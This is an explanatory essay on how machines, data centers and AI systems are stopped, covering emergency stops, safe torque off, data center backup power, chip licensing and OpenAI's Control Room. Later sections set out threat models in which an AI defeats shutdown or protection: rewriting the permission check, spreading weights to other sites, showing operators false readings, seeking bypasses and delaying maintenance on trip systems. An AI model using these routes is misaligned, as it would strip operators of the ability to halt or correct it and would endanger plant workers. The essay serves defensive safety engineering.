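Factory machines vary so much that no single way of stopping suits them all. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three:

| Stop category | What happens | Power to the motors afterward | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once, and the machine coasts or a mechanical brake stops it | Off | A small conveyor |
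| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control, then power goes off | Off | A heavy spindle |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine under control and stay powered | On | A robot arm that holds its position while a worker loads a part |

The standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, allows only stop categories 0 and 1, both of which end with the motors without power. The emergency stop must work at all times and override every other function. It must stay in effect until someone resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine.

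The usual red emergency stop button carries current through closed contacts, so a cut wire stops the machine. Pressing the button mechanically forces the contacts apart, even if they have lightly welded together. Someone still has to notice the danger and reach the button in time, so ISO 13850 does not allow it to substitute for guards and interlocks.

### How a motor loses its torque while the software runs

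Cutting the main supply to a machine can be slow, and frequent switching wears out the contacts. Many machines instead use safe torque off, a function that IEC 61800-5-2 defines for electric drives.

A drive converts alternating current from the grid into direct current, which six transistors then feed to the motor's three windings. Each winding has an upper transistor that connects it to the positive side of the supply and a lower one that connects it to the negative side. Thousands of times a second, software selects which transistors should conduct, and circuits called gate drivers convert its signals into the voltages that switch them. The changing currents create a rotating magnetic field that turns the rotor.

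Safe torque off interrupts this chain between the software and the transistors. In a typical design, one safety input powers the gate drivers for the upper transistors and another powers the gate drivers for the lower ones. A safety relay keeps both inputs at 24 volts while the machine is allowed to run. Pressing the emergency stop removes that voltage, so the gate drivers lose power and the transistors stop conducting. Current must flow through both an upper and a lower transistor to pass through the motor, so losing either input is enough, just as opening either trip breaker drops a reactor's rods.

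When safe torque off is active, the drive's software may keep calculating switching patterns, but they no longer reach the transistors. The drive's processor can still report the motor's position and communicate with the rest of the plant, which makes restarting quick, but it cannot restore the torque. Safe torque off passes the test of controller independence if hardwired contacts supply its two inputs. If a programmable safety controller supplies them, the result depends on who can reprogram that controller, which was the weakness the Triton attackers tried to exploit.

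Even when it works, the function leaves high voltage inside the drive, so an electrician must still disconnect the supply before touching anything. A permanent-magnet motor can also jerk by up to half an electrical turn if two transistors in different phases fail by short-circuiting. In a motor with four pairs of poles, that is an eighth of a turn of the shaft.

### Spinning masses and raised loads

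A motor without torque cannot slow anything down. Take a 200-kilogram steel rotor with a radius of 0.3 meters that spins at 3,000 revolutions a minute. Its moment of inertia is 9 kg·m², and its kinetic energy is

½ × 9 × 314² ≈ 444,000 joules

If friction supplies 10 newton-meters of torque, the rotor takes nearly five minutes to coast to rest. A drive that brakes with 300 newton-meters stops it in about nine seconds. Removing the power immediately would leave a worker who reached into the machine in danger for about 30 times as long, so a category 1 stop is safer here.

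But a category 1 stop relies on the drive to slow the motor during those nine seconds. If the drive's software is faulty or hostile, it could hold the speed or accelerate. The usual safeguard is a timer that the controller can't extend. It runs outside the drive's ordinary software and triggers safe torque off after, say, ten seconds, whatever the motor is doing.

An electromagnet drops its load when it loses power. This makes a control rod that hangs from one fail-safe, because the rod is meant to fall. It also makes a crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet dangerous, so the crane may need a backup battery to hold its load through a power cut. Elevators and vertical robot axes generally use a brake that a spring closes and a current holds open, so losing power locks the load in place.

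A well-designed stop closes such a brake before removing the motor's torque. If the torque disappears at once and the brake takes a tenth of a second to grip, the load falls freely for about 5 centimeters. If the brake takes three-tenths of a second, the load falls about 44 centimeters. A power failure may remove the torque before the brake grips, and a worn brake may slip, so workers should not stand under the load.

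### What the robot standards require

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots, and ISO (2025) published the current edition of Part 1 in February 2025. A robot needs an emergency stop and a separate protective stop, which lets a light curtain or other safeguard halt the arm automatically. The new edition states more explicitly how reliable each safety function must be and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. Part 2 incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share their workspace with people.

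The standard also includes a form of dead-man control. Someone who programs a robot from inside its guarded area must keep a hand-held switch in its middle position while the arm moves, at no more than 250 millimeters a second. The robot stops if the person's hand goes limp and releases the switch, or clenches in alarm and squeezes it past the middle.

These rules are written for robots that stay upright when they stop. According to the proposal for a new standard, published by the British standards body BSI, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively.

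The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". It had reached the committee draft stage by mid-2026, so its requirements can still change. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule. The drafters want to specify safe outcomes and leave manufacturers to choose how to achieve them.

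Research has not filled the gap. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, including falls and collisions, and far fewer with standards or cybersecurity. Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, reports a new international standard for how well legged robots cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles. Good footing makes a fall less likely, but it does not determine what the robot should do when someone presses the stop button.

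### A robot that falls when it loses power

A category 0 stop on a standing humanoid robot replaces one hazard with another, because the joints go limp and the robot falls. Suppose the robot weighs 70 kilograms and its center of mass is a meter above the floor. If its body drops 80 centimeters, the fall takes about 0.4 seconds and releases roughly 550 joules. A person standing beside it has almost no time to move.

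Agility Robotics has gone further than most companies to deal with this for Digit, a two-legged robot that moves containers in warehouses. The company's *Built for the Real World* says that the third generation of Digit had a remote emergency stop as its only functional safety feature. In March 2025, the company announced a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, this keeps the motors powered after someone presses the button until the robot can stop gently.

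Digit also has a separate safety controller that meets performance level d, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports. This level allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, so a robot that works 2,000 hours a year would have up to a 0.2% chance of such a failure each year. That figure covers only the functions that the safety controller performs. It excludes failures of the balancing software, which the robot needs to come to rest without falling.

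Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that there were "zero" humanoid robots safe enough to work beside people without barriers. Agility is trying to change this with its next model, Digit 5. In *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, Tangermann (2026) describes how the robot's sensors detect people and how it moves aside, stops or lowers itself to a seated position when they approach.

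Sitting down is a sensible choice because a robot close to the floor has little energy left to release. But sitting down takes time, a charged battery and a working controller, so a robot whose controller has failed may not manage it. The description of Digit 5 comes mainly from the company and a promotional video, which do not show how the robot behaves after a controller failure.

### Stored energy, safe states and who can interfere

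| Device | Energy it uses | Safe state | Who or what can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic air brake | Compressed air on each car | Train at rest, for as long as the air lasts | A driver who keeps the pipe full; a slow leak |
| Hand brake | A person's effort when setting it | Train at rest indefinitely | A crew that sets too few; anyone who releases it |
| Dead-man pedal | The train's brakes | Train at rest | The weight of a leg; a wedged stick |
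| Vigilance device | The train's brakes | Train at rest | A dangerous speed reached before the cycle ends; faulty wiring |
| Safe torque off | None | Motor without torque, if nothing can fall or coast | Someone who rewires its inputs or controls the device that supplies them |
| Category 1 stop | Power from the drive | Machine at rest, then without power | The drive's software, until an independent timer acts |
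| Sitting down, legged robot | The robot's battery | Robot close to the floor | A fault in the balancing software; an empty battery |

Stop devices are hardest for a controller to defeat when they depend on it least. Safe torque off works without the drive's software, and a train's brakes apply when the brake pipe parts, without any action by the locomotive. A legged robot is at the other extreme, because the system that might have failed also has to carry out the stop.

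Designers can reduce that dependence. A robot could use joints that lock or give way slowly without power, or work under an overhead support that catches it. A simpler measure is keeping people at least the robot's height away, so that a fall harms only the robot and its load. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that engineers must approve an autonomous robot's exit states in advance, so that withdrawing its permission to act triggers the right response for what it is doing at that moment. A robot with empty hands might sit down, while one holding a container over a conveyor might first have to put the container down. Each extra step makes the stop gentler but keeps the robot powered and under the controller's control for longer.

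## Data centers: built to keep running

A data center is easier to stop than a legged robot, which falls when it loses power. Without electricity, a data center's chips stop computing, and the building has no equivalent of decay heat because nearly all of its heat comes from that electricity. It would be easy to make a data center shut down on loss of power, but operators spend heavily to keep it running through outages because their customers expect the computing to continue.

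### Batteries, generators and spare sites

In a well-protected data center, each server has two power supplies on separate electrical paths, and either can carry the full load. Each path runs through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over when the grid voltage sags. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by NERC, the organization that sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes the main types. A central UPS switches 2 to 5 megawatts of load to a bank of batteries, while smaller units of 3 to 4 kilowatts sit in individual racks. The batteries only need to last until the backup generators are running. A third type uses a spinning flywheel to drive a generator until a diesel engine starts.

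Cooling needs backup too, because processors switch themselves off when they get too hot. A site that kept its power but lost its cooling would still stop. Without cooling, a hall with 1 megawatt of servers and 3,000 cubic meters of air would warm by about 17°C in the first minute if the air absorbed all the heat. Equipment and walls absorb some of it, so the actual warming would be slower.

If a whole site fails, software can move its work to another site. InfoQ's *Building Reliability into the Cloud* describes a system that detects trouble in one region, redirects traffic to another and confirms that service has recovered, without first calling a person.

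| Element | What sets it off | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Second power path | The first path fails | Servers draw all their power from the second |
| UPS | Grid voltage sags or disappears | Batteries or a flywheel take over at once |
| Generator | The grid does not return | An engine starts and supplies the UPS |
| Spare cooling | A pump or chiller stops | Another one takes over |
| Automatic failover | A site stops responding | Other sites take over its work |

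Each of these losses would count toward a shutdown in a de-energize-to-trip circuit, but in a data center each one starts something that prevents a shutdown. Even a single broken wire can have this effect, because American rules for emergency power systems require a generator to start if a wire in its start circuit breaks.

### What 99.995% availability means

The Uptime Institute, an organization that certifies data centers, sorts them into four tiers. Its standard no longer assigns an availability to each tier, but the industry still quotes the old figures. A year has 525,600 minutes, so 99.995% availability allows

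525,600 × 0.00005 ≈ 26 minutes

of downtime a year.

| Tier | Design | Availability | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One path, no spare components | 99.671% | 28.8 hours |
| II | One path, some spare components | 99.741% | 22.7 hours |
| III | Staff can take any component out of service without stopping the computers | 99.982% | 1.6 hours |
| IV | Any single failure leaves the computers running | 99.995% | 26 minutes |

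These figures depend on failures being independent. Suppose each of two power paths is out of service 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year. If the outages are independent, both paths are down together for about 13 minutes a year. If 5% of each path's downtime has a cause that affects both, they are down together for over two hours a year.

Software can be such a cause. On December 11, 2024, OpenAI, which was running hundreds of computing clusters around the world, rolled out a change to its monitoring software. The change caused all its services to fail or slow severely. Full recovery took 4 hours and 22 minutes, ten times the annual downtime allowed for power and cooling at a Tier IV site.

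### Emergency power-off buttons

Many server rooms have an emergency power-off (EPO) button, usually near the exit, that disconnects the computers, their batteries and the room's air conditioning. It mainly protects firefighters, who might otherwise spray water on equipment still powered by a UPS after someone had cut the grid supply. Stopping the fans also limits the spread of smoke.

The American electrical code lets designers use more flexible wiring in a computer room, for example under a raised floor, if the room has such a disconnect to cut all the power. Rooms that follow the ordinary wiring rules do not need one. The code also exempts some critical sites if they have trained staff present around the clock and an approved procedure for removing power.

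Operators like these exceptions because the button cuts both power paths, defeating the redundancy they paid for. A visitor who mistakes it for a door release can shut down the room. If recovery takes two hours, the press uses up more than four years of a Tier IV site's downtime allowance. Operators who have to keep the button put it under a cover, often with an alarm.

Unlike a factory emergency stop, many emergency power-off buttons need power to work. Pressing one energizes a shunt trip coil in each breaker, so a cut wire disables the button.

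Data centers sometimes have to cut power in an emergency, and doing so can disrupt services for days. In October 2022 a battery caught fire at a data center in Pangyo, South Korea, and the building's power had to be cut so that firefighters could use water. This took down KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messaging service, along with related payment and taxi services. Full recovery took about five days.

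### How Virginia's data centers left the grid together

A data center can disconnect from the grid without stopping. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia and caused a permanent fault. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, which produced six short faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted no more than 66 milliseconds, but the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

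About 1,500 megawatts of data center load disconnected from the grid. NERC found that the utility's equipment did not disconnect any of it. Many of the data centers were set to switch to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute and to stay on it until someone reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts disconnected at that moment and stayed off the grid for hours. Grid frequency rose to 60.047 hertz, and operators had to lower the voltage.

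PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several other states, had a similar loss of load in February 2025 and its largest ever on July 22, 2026. That morning, one line failed and nearly 3,000 megawatts of data centers switched to backup. The drop in load raised the voltage, which caused about 1,100 megawatts more to disconnect. The net loss was about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of PJM's total load.

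Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. Companies had copied the same designs from campus to campus, so thousands of devices reacted to the same dip in the same way. For the grid, this was a common-cause failure, though it looked like a success inside the buildings because the computers kept running.

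Regulators now want data centers to stay connected through brief dips. A Texas requirement to do so took effect on August 1, 2026, and PJM expects national standards in 2027.

### What the Texas "kill switch" disconnects

Texas also wants to be able to disconnect data centers from the grid on purpose. Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, and Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports that people call its remote disconnection provision a "kill switch". According to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, the provision covers non-critical customers that connected to high-voltage lines after December 31, 2025. Utilities can cut them off when the grid is so short of power that some customers must lose their supply.

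The name is misleading if it suggests that the computers stop. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* also allows an earlier step. Once the grid operator has used nearly all of its market reserves, it can have large customers either reduce their load or run their own backup generators. Both choices relieve the grid equally, and running the generators keeps the data center working.

Another dispute concerned data centers that share a site with a power plant. The grid operator worried that companies would pair a huge data center with a small generator just to prevent the operator from curtailing most of the load. According to White & Case, the state's utility commission sided with the operator in July 2026 and rejected the developers' argument for a more limited duty to curtail. This dispute, too, was about how much power the grid has available, not whether anyone should be able to stop the computing.

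A data center that loses grid power can therefore keep running until its backup fuel runs out. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site needs about 27,000 liters an hour. The Uptime Institute's standard requires at least 12 hours of fuel, which is about 320,000 liters for a site that size. The site could run longer for as long as trucks kept delivering fuel, and a site with its own gas turbines could run until someone closed the pipeline. To stop the computers quickly, someone has to break the circuit between the backup supplies and the servers, as an EPO button does.

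### OpenAI's Control Room

A power cut is also a crude way to stop one AI system in a building that runs thousands of other jobs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement dated November 18, 2026, describes safeguards for the company's models from training to public release. One safeguard halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system behind that figure. It covers inference, which means running a trained or partly trained model to produce output, including during training and testing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how the system stops a job. A separate monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model under training. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output,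 the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores recent permissions instead of checking each one again. A model that writes 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second could produce 3,500 in that time. OpenAI aims to make the stop immediate.

Stopping a particular job requires a working command. If the monitor misses the problem or its message never arrives, the job keeps its permission and continues. But if Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns. In that respect the design resembles de-energize-to-trip, with permission in place of current. A simple kill command lacks this protection because an attacker could disable the system that sends it.

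The same statement includes a trip that depends on detection. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that models are trained without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. If the monitoring missed the connection, it would not trigger this stop.

Detection and human judgment may also take much longer than the stop itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that, under rules announced in August 2026, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff would then be expected to pause any activity that likely violated critical security boundaries.

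Whether Control Room is controller-independent depends on what the models can access. A model that could rewrite the permission check would be like the Triton attackers, who tried to reprogram the safety controllers. Halting a model's output also does not stop an ordinary program it has already started on another machine.

It is easier to accept a system that refuses all requests after a fault in research, where a false stop wastes time and computing. OpenAI's public services use a different architecture with its own means of taking models offline. A similar fault there could cut off every customer at once.

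### Chips that stop without a license

A closer equivalent to de-energize-to-trip would be a chip that needs regular permission to run. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, have proposed this under the name "offline licensing". The issuer, perhaps a regulator or the manufacturer, signs a digital license for one chip and a limited amount of use. The chip checks the signature against a key built into its hardware, then counts down as it works. At zero it stops or slows sharply, so the issuer can shut it down by not issuing another license. The license can arrive by any route, even on a memory stick, so the chip needs no internet connection.

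The length of each license determines both how fast the issuer can stop a chip and how well the chip survives a fault in the licensing system. The table assumes continuous use.

| License lasts | Chip renews it every | Chip stops after the issuer refuses renewal | Renewal outage that is always harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Day | 29–30 days | Up to 29 days |
| 1 day | Hour | 23–24 hours | Up to 23 hours |
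| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 55–60 minutes | Up to 55 minutes |

No settings give both a fast stop and a long tolerance for outages. Control Room's stored permissions involve the same tradeoff on a scale of seconds. A month-long license might enforce an export rule, but it would be useless against a model that was attacking computers that afternoon.

The technology is also unfinished. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, gave controls built into AI chips their lowest readiness rating, meaning these controls lack even working prototypes. They gave their highest rating to data center controls, such as switches that disable a center's chips, because these face no technological obstacle.

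The chip's owner physically possesses it and may have a well-equipped laboratory, so the secrets inside must survive deliberate attack. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss the theft of a chip's private key, which would let the owner fake the chip's location. Similarly, a thief who stole a license issuer's signing key could write unlimited licenses. One proposed defense is an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of such a secure add-on in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

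Even without retrofitting, older chips might matter less over time. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, chips made before a licensing rule would supply a tenth of total capacity two years later, though that would still be enough to run many copies of a model.

In August 2025 David Reber, the chief security officer of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers and a single point of failure. With an expiring license, an attacker has no shutdown command to send, but can still shut the chips down by blocking renewals for long enough. Hospitals or power companies that use the chips would then lose them for no good reason.

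A government could also refuse renewals to put pressure on a foreign customer. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia the week before Reber's statement over suspicions that its chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, which the company denied. Requiring two of three independent bodies to sign each license would stop any one body from issuing or blocking licenses alone, but it would not help if one government controlled all three.

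Forkast reported in August 2026 that a US bill called the Kill Switch Act was still before Congress. A related bill, the Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips for export to verify their location, but not to stop working when a license runs out.

### Copies elsewhere

Switching off one site stops the copies of a model running there, but it does not erase the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with another copy of the weights can start the model again. A model with a trillion one-byte weights occupies a terabyte. Copying it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes, less time than a data center can run on its generators.

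Failover software makes this worse because it cannot distinguish a deliberate power cut from an accidental one. If operators cut the power without first disabling failover, the software may restart the model in another region. Scher and Thiergart add that improvements in distributed training let many data centers work as one, so even a large training run may have no single site to switch off.

Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward to shut down an AI system that exists only in data centers. They doubt anyone could shut it down once it had spread across personal computers, and the remedies they list for further study include shutting down parts of the electrical grid. The largest models are harder to spread this way because a one-terabyte model needs at least eight chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each, far more than a home computer has. Smaller models don't have this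 limit, and a group of home computers could run a large model slowly, with each computer running part of it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists distribution, human dependence and the difficulty of detection as reasons why an off switch may not be enough. Dependence matters even when the switch works. OpenAI's 2024 outage showed that one change inside a company can stop its models everywhere, including in products other businesses have built on them. Someone deciding whether to order such a stop, in response to an alarm that may be false, knows that stopping will cause harm immediately. Customers can make that decision easier by keeping a simpler backup system ready, provided it does not run on the same model.

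## Physical limits on a plant controlled by AI

Switching off the computers that run an AI system ends its commands, but the plant it was controlling may still be hot or pressurized, or have machinery spinning. The people nearby then depend on protections built into the plant. They also need those protections while the AI system is running, if its commands are wrong or hostile.

### How far AI controls physical equipment

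Most AI in industrial plants predicts or advises. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, describes predictive models used close to the machinery to detect failing equipment. Language models are mostly used in the business offices. Some local controllers already run small pretrained models for tasks such as balancing loads.

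A few systems adjust the process themselves. In early 2022, software from the Japanese company Yokogawa controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. The software used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve its score. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) applies the method to holding the plasma in position in a fusion device.

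Automatic control of a fission reactor's power is older than these methods. Test procedures from NETL, a research reactor laboratory at the University of Texas, cover an automatic mode that moves one control rod to reach a chosen power. A limit on the reactor period, the time in which power grows about 2.7-fold, keeps this mode from raising power too fast.

### Purdue's remotely controlled reactor

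PUR-1 is a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, rated at 12 kilowatts of heat. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) announced that a team had adjusted the reactor's power automatically from Idaho, through a cloud service in Virginia. The researchers began with a conventional control loop and then added a reinforcement learning model. The system smoothed out small fluctuations in power without anyone at the reactor moving a rod by hand.

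*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate test rig in the reactor pool, with its own controller and an auxiliary rod that changes reactivity slightly. Measurements leave the reactor's control system through a data diode, which lets data through in only one direction. A computer model of the reactor uses these measurements to choose the auxiliary rod's next movement. Its commands go only to the test rig, not to the reactor's three control rods.

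The model has to keep up with a control system that updates once a second. Sending encrypted data took about 0.39 seconds, which left 0.61 seconds for the calculations. Over a full operating cycle, predicted power differed from measured power by an average of 9.2%. That would be a large error in a trip circuit, but the trips did not use the model.

The reactor's protection system stayed outside the automatic controller. The design submitted to the NRC had three trips on high power and one on a rapid change in power. The rods must be fully inserted within one second of a scram signal (Ray, *Designing a Digital Control System for Purdue University*, 2016). Under the NRC's *PUR-1 Technical Specifications* (2020), staff check the scram functions before each day's startup and measure the rods' drop times every year.

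This protection includes software. According to Power Magazine's *Fully Digital Nuclear I&C Upgrade Gets ‘Unprecedented’ NRC License*, PUR-1 was the first American reactor with a license for fully digital instruments and controls. The protection's independence from the AI system therefore depends on the one-way connection and on who can reprogram the protection. The auxiliary rod's small effect is a second limit, because no command can make the rod add more reactivity than it holds. Chang and colleagues suggested the same approach for future plants like EBR-II, where withdrawing a control rod could have added more reactivity than the core's feedback could offset.

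The demonstration provides little evidence about the harder part of reactor safety, which is removing decay heat after shutdown. By the decay-heat formula, after a year at full power, PUR-1 would give off only about 130 watts one hour after shutdown, while a power reactor would give off tens of megawatts.

### Research and regulation

Other work on AI reactor control remains in simulation. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model trained to choose control rod movements that would bring a simulated reactor to a requested power. The model came within 1% of the target in 6% of runs when trained on 1,000 examples, and in 92% when trained on 100,000. With the larger training set, no run ended more than 10% off.

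The team tested each version in 2,000 runs. With no large errors in that many runs, the true rate could be as high as 0.15% (with 95% confidence), or 1,500 per million. The NRC estimated 22 failures per million demands for a Westinghouse protection system. A missed power target is much less serious than a failed scram, but the comparison shows how much more testing a safety function would need. The task was a single step under normal conditions, without faulty sensors, and Lee and colleagues do not present the model as a safety system on its own.

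American rules are moving toward fewer operators per reactor. A new licensing framework, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026, and the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026) notes that it allows "generally licensed" operators, who do not need individual licenses from the NRC. Power Magazine reports that Part 57, a proposed framework for very small reactors, could allow remote and autonomous operation and let one licensed operator oversee a fleet. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* says the agency sought comments on autonomous operation, among other subjects, by June 15.

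Part 57 was probably still a proposal in late October. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) reports that the NRC called a different rule, issued on October 22, its first major change to reactor regulations since President Trump ordered faster reviews in May 2025.

Rules specific to AI are less developed. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, found that regulators recognized the need for them but had taken few concrete steps. The most significant guidance they knew of was an NRC strategic plan that sorts uses of AI by their degree of automation.

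### Separating control from protection

Like reactors, most hazardous plants keep the system that runs the process separate from the one that trips it.

This division suits AI because a high-pressure trip works the same way whatever caused the pressure to rise. If engineers replace a simple controller with one whose decisions they cannot predict, they still only have to show that the trip works under every condition the new controller could create. Those conditions cover a wider range than normal operation, and the original safety analysis may not have included them all.

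The protection also has to be independent of the controller, which includes ensuring that the controller can't change the trip limits. Even then, a capable controller working against its operators would have other options.

An AI controlling the plant could hold it just below a trip limit for months, or in a state where the safeguard has little margin. The Chernobyl crew unintentionally put their reactor in a low-margin state when they withdrew most of the control rods. Automatic systems need to enforce limits on such states.

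The AI could also get around the protection system through people. If it reports a faulty sensor and asks for a bypass, staff may grant one, especially if each trip costs the company money. It could show staff false readings, so they need some instruments whose readings do not pass through it. If it also plans maintenance, it could postpone work on the protection system or give every channel the same wrong setting. At Salem, neglected maintenance accidentally disabled both trip breakers.

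CISA lists several of these routes as ordinary risks of using AI in a plant, including bypassed safety processes, false alarms and operators who miss a danger because the AI missed it. The same defenses apply whether the cause is error or hostility. Whoever approves a bypass needs evidence that does not come from the controller, and inspections of the protection system should follow a schedule that the controller cannot change.

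### A turbine with two mechanical safeguards

A steam turbine shows what physical protection can and cannot prevent. Suppose an AI system controls a boiler and a turbine that drives a generator at 3,000 revolutions a minute. If the generator suddenly disconnects from the grid, it no longer resists the turbine, so the steam speeds the turbine up, and the rotor bursts if it spins fast enough.

A traditional overspeed trip is a bolt inside the shaft, slightly off center, that a spring holds in place. The outward force on the bolt is

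F = mω²r

where m is its mass, ω the shaft's speed in radians per second and r the distance of its center of mass from the axis. For a 100-gram bolt 1 centimeter off center, the force is 99 newtons at normal speed and 119 newtons at 110% of normal speed. If the spring holds with 119 newtons, the bolt starts to move at that point. Moving outward increases r and therefore the force, so the bolt snaps out and hits a lever. The lever releases the oil pressure that holds the steam valves open, and springs close them.

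The trip has to be fast. If the rotor stores as much energy as the turbine delivers in four seconds at full output, full steam with no load takes it from 100% to 110% speed in

4 × (1.1² − 1) = 0.84 seconds

and to 120%, a common limit for such rotors, 0.92 seconds later. The valves have to close within that second interval.

The boiler has a spring-loaded relief valve. It needs to be large enough to release all the steam the boiler can make, with no other valve in the pipe that could block it.

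| Harm | Do the two devices prevent it? | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rotor bursts from overspeed | Yes | Deposits jam the steam valves; the bolt sticks |
| Boiler bursts from excess pressure | Yes | The valve corrodes shut; overheated steel fails at normal pressure |
| Steel weakens or cracks over time | No | The controller runs the plant too hot or starts it too quickly |
| Customers lose power or heat | No | The controller shuts the plant down or keeps output low |
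| Exhaust pollutes the air | No | The controller burns fuel badly |

Slow damage can come from small changes. Steel under load at high temperature gradually stretches until it breaks. A common rule of thumb, the Larson-Miller relation, holds that for a given load

T × (20 + log₁₀ t) = constant

where T is the absolute temperature and t the time to failure in hours. A steam pipe that would last 200,000 hours at 540°C would last only about 49,000 at 560°C. A controller could therefore use up three-quarters of the pipe's life with a 20-degree change that never approaches the pressure or speed limit. Catching this requires a separate temperature record and regular inspection of the steel.

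Neither device measures what a plant makes. A relief valve in a drug factory keeps a vessel from bursting, but it does not detect a toxic batch. Detecting one requires a laboratory test that the controller does not run.

Mechanical devices also have drawbacks. Testing an overspeed bolt usually means running the turbine above its normal speed, and an untested bolt can stick. Many newer turbines use several electronic speed sensors and trip when enough of them detect overspeed. These systems are easier to test, but they may contain software that someone could change. An operator worried about a hostile controller could use both the bolt and the electronic sensors.

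### Cyber-informed engineering

Idaho National Laboratory already promotes this approach as cyber-informed engineering, which the U.S. Department of Energy adopted in a 2022 national strategy. Engineers first identify the worst outcomes an attacker could cause by controlling the plant's software. They then look for physical design changes that would prevent those outcomes or make them less severe, rather than relying only on keeping attackers out.

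The 2007 Aurora test at the laboratory showed why. Researchers sent commands that repeatedly disconnected a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator from the grid and reconnected it out of step. The shocks wrecked the generator. The breaker was built to carry out these commands, so it gave no protection even though it worked properly. A separate relay can prevent the damage by blocking reconnection until the generator is back in step.

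Another typical example is a pump that adds a treatment chemical to drinking water. If the pump can deliver 20 times the normal dose, a bad command can poison the supply. Replacing it with one that can deliver at most 1.5 times the normal dose reduces this risk, but the concentration also depends on the water flow. If the controller cuts the flow to a tenth of normal, the smaller pump can still produce 15 times the normal concentration. A hardwired switch that stops the pump at low flow prevents this, and a small supply tank that staff refill daily limits the total amount of chemical the pump can add between refills.

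Engineers can use this method without knowing whether a bad command will come from an intruder, a programming error or an AI system, which makes it useful for plants run by AI. But it only covers outcomes that the engineers thought of. Limiting one piece of equipment, such as the dosing pump, may not limit the harm, because a controller can combine several permitted actions. Physical limits also reduce flexibility, since the smaller pump could not deliver a large dose even if contaminated source water required one.

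### Where "off" is not safe

The turbine has a reasonably simple safe state, although its bearings need oil until the rotor stops. In other facilities, stopping everything leaves an existing hazard in place or creates a new one.

| Facility | If everything stops | Fallback that does not need the main controller |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | Decay heat continues | Passive cooling, for as long as the grace period lasts |
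| Chemical batch | The reaction may continue without cooling or stirring | Shutting off the feed; a gravity-fed tank of coolant or a chemical that stops the reaction |
| Water supply | Tanks drain, pressure falls, and dirty groundwater can enter the pipes | Water towers; pumps at a fixed speed; manual valves |
| Hospital | Ventilators and other vital equipment stop | Batteries, generators and staff working by hand |
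| Power grid | Customers lose supply, and many power plants can't restart without outside power | Local speed governors; relays that disconnect some customers |

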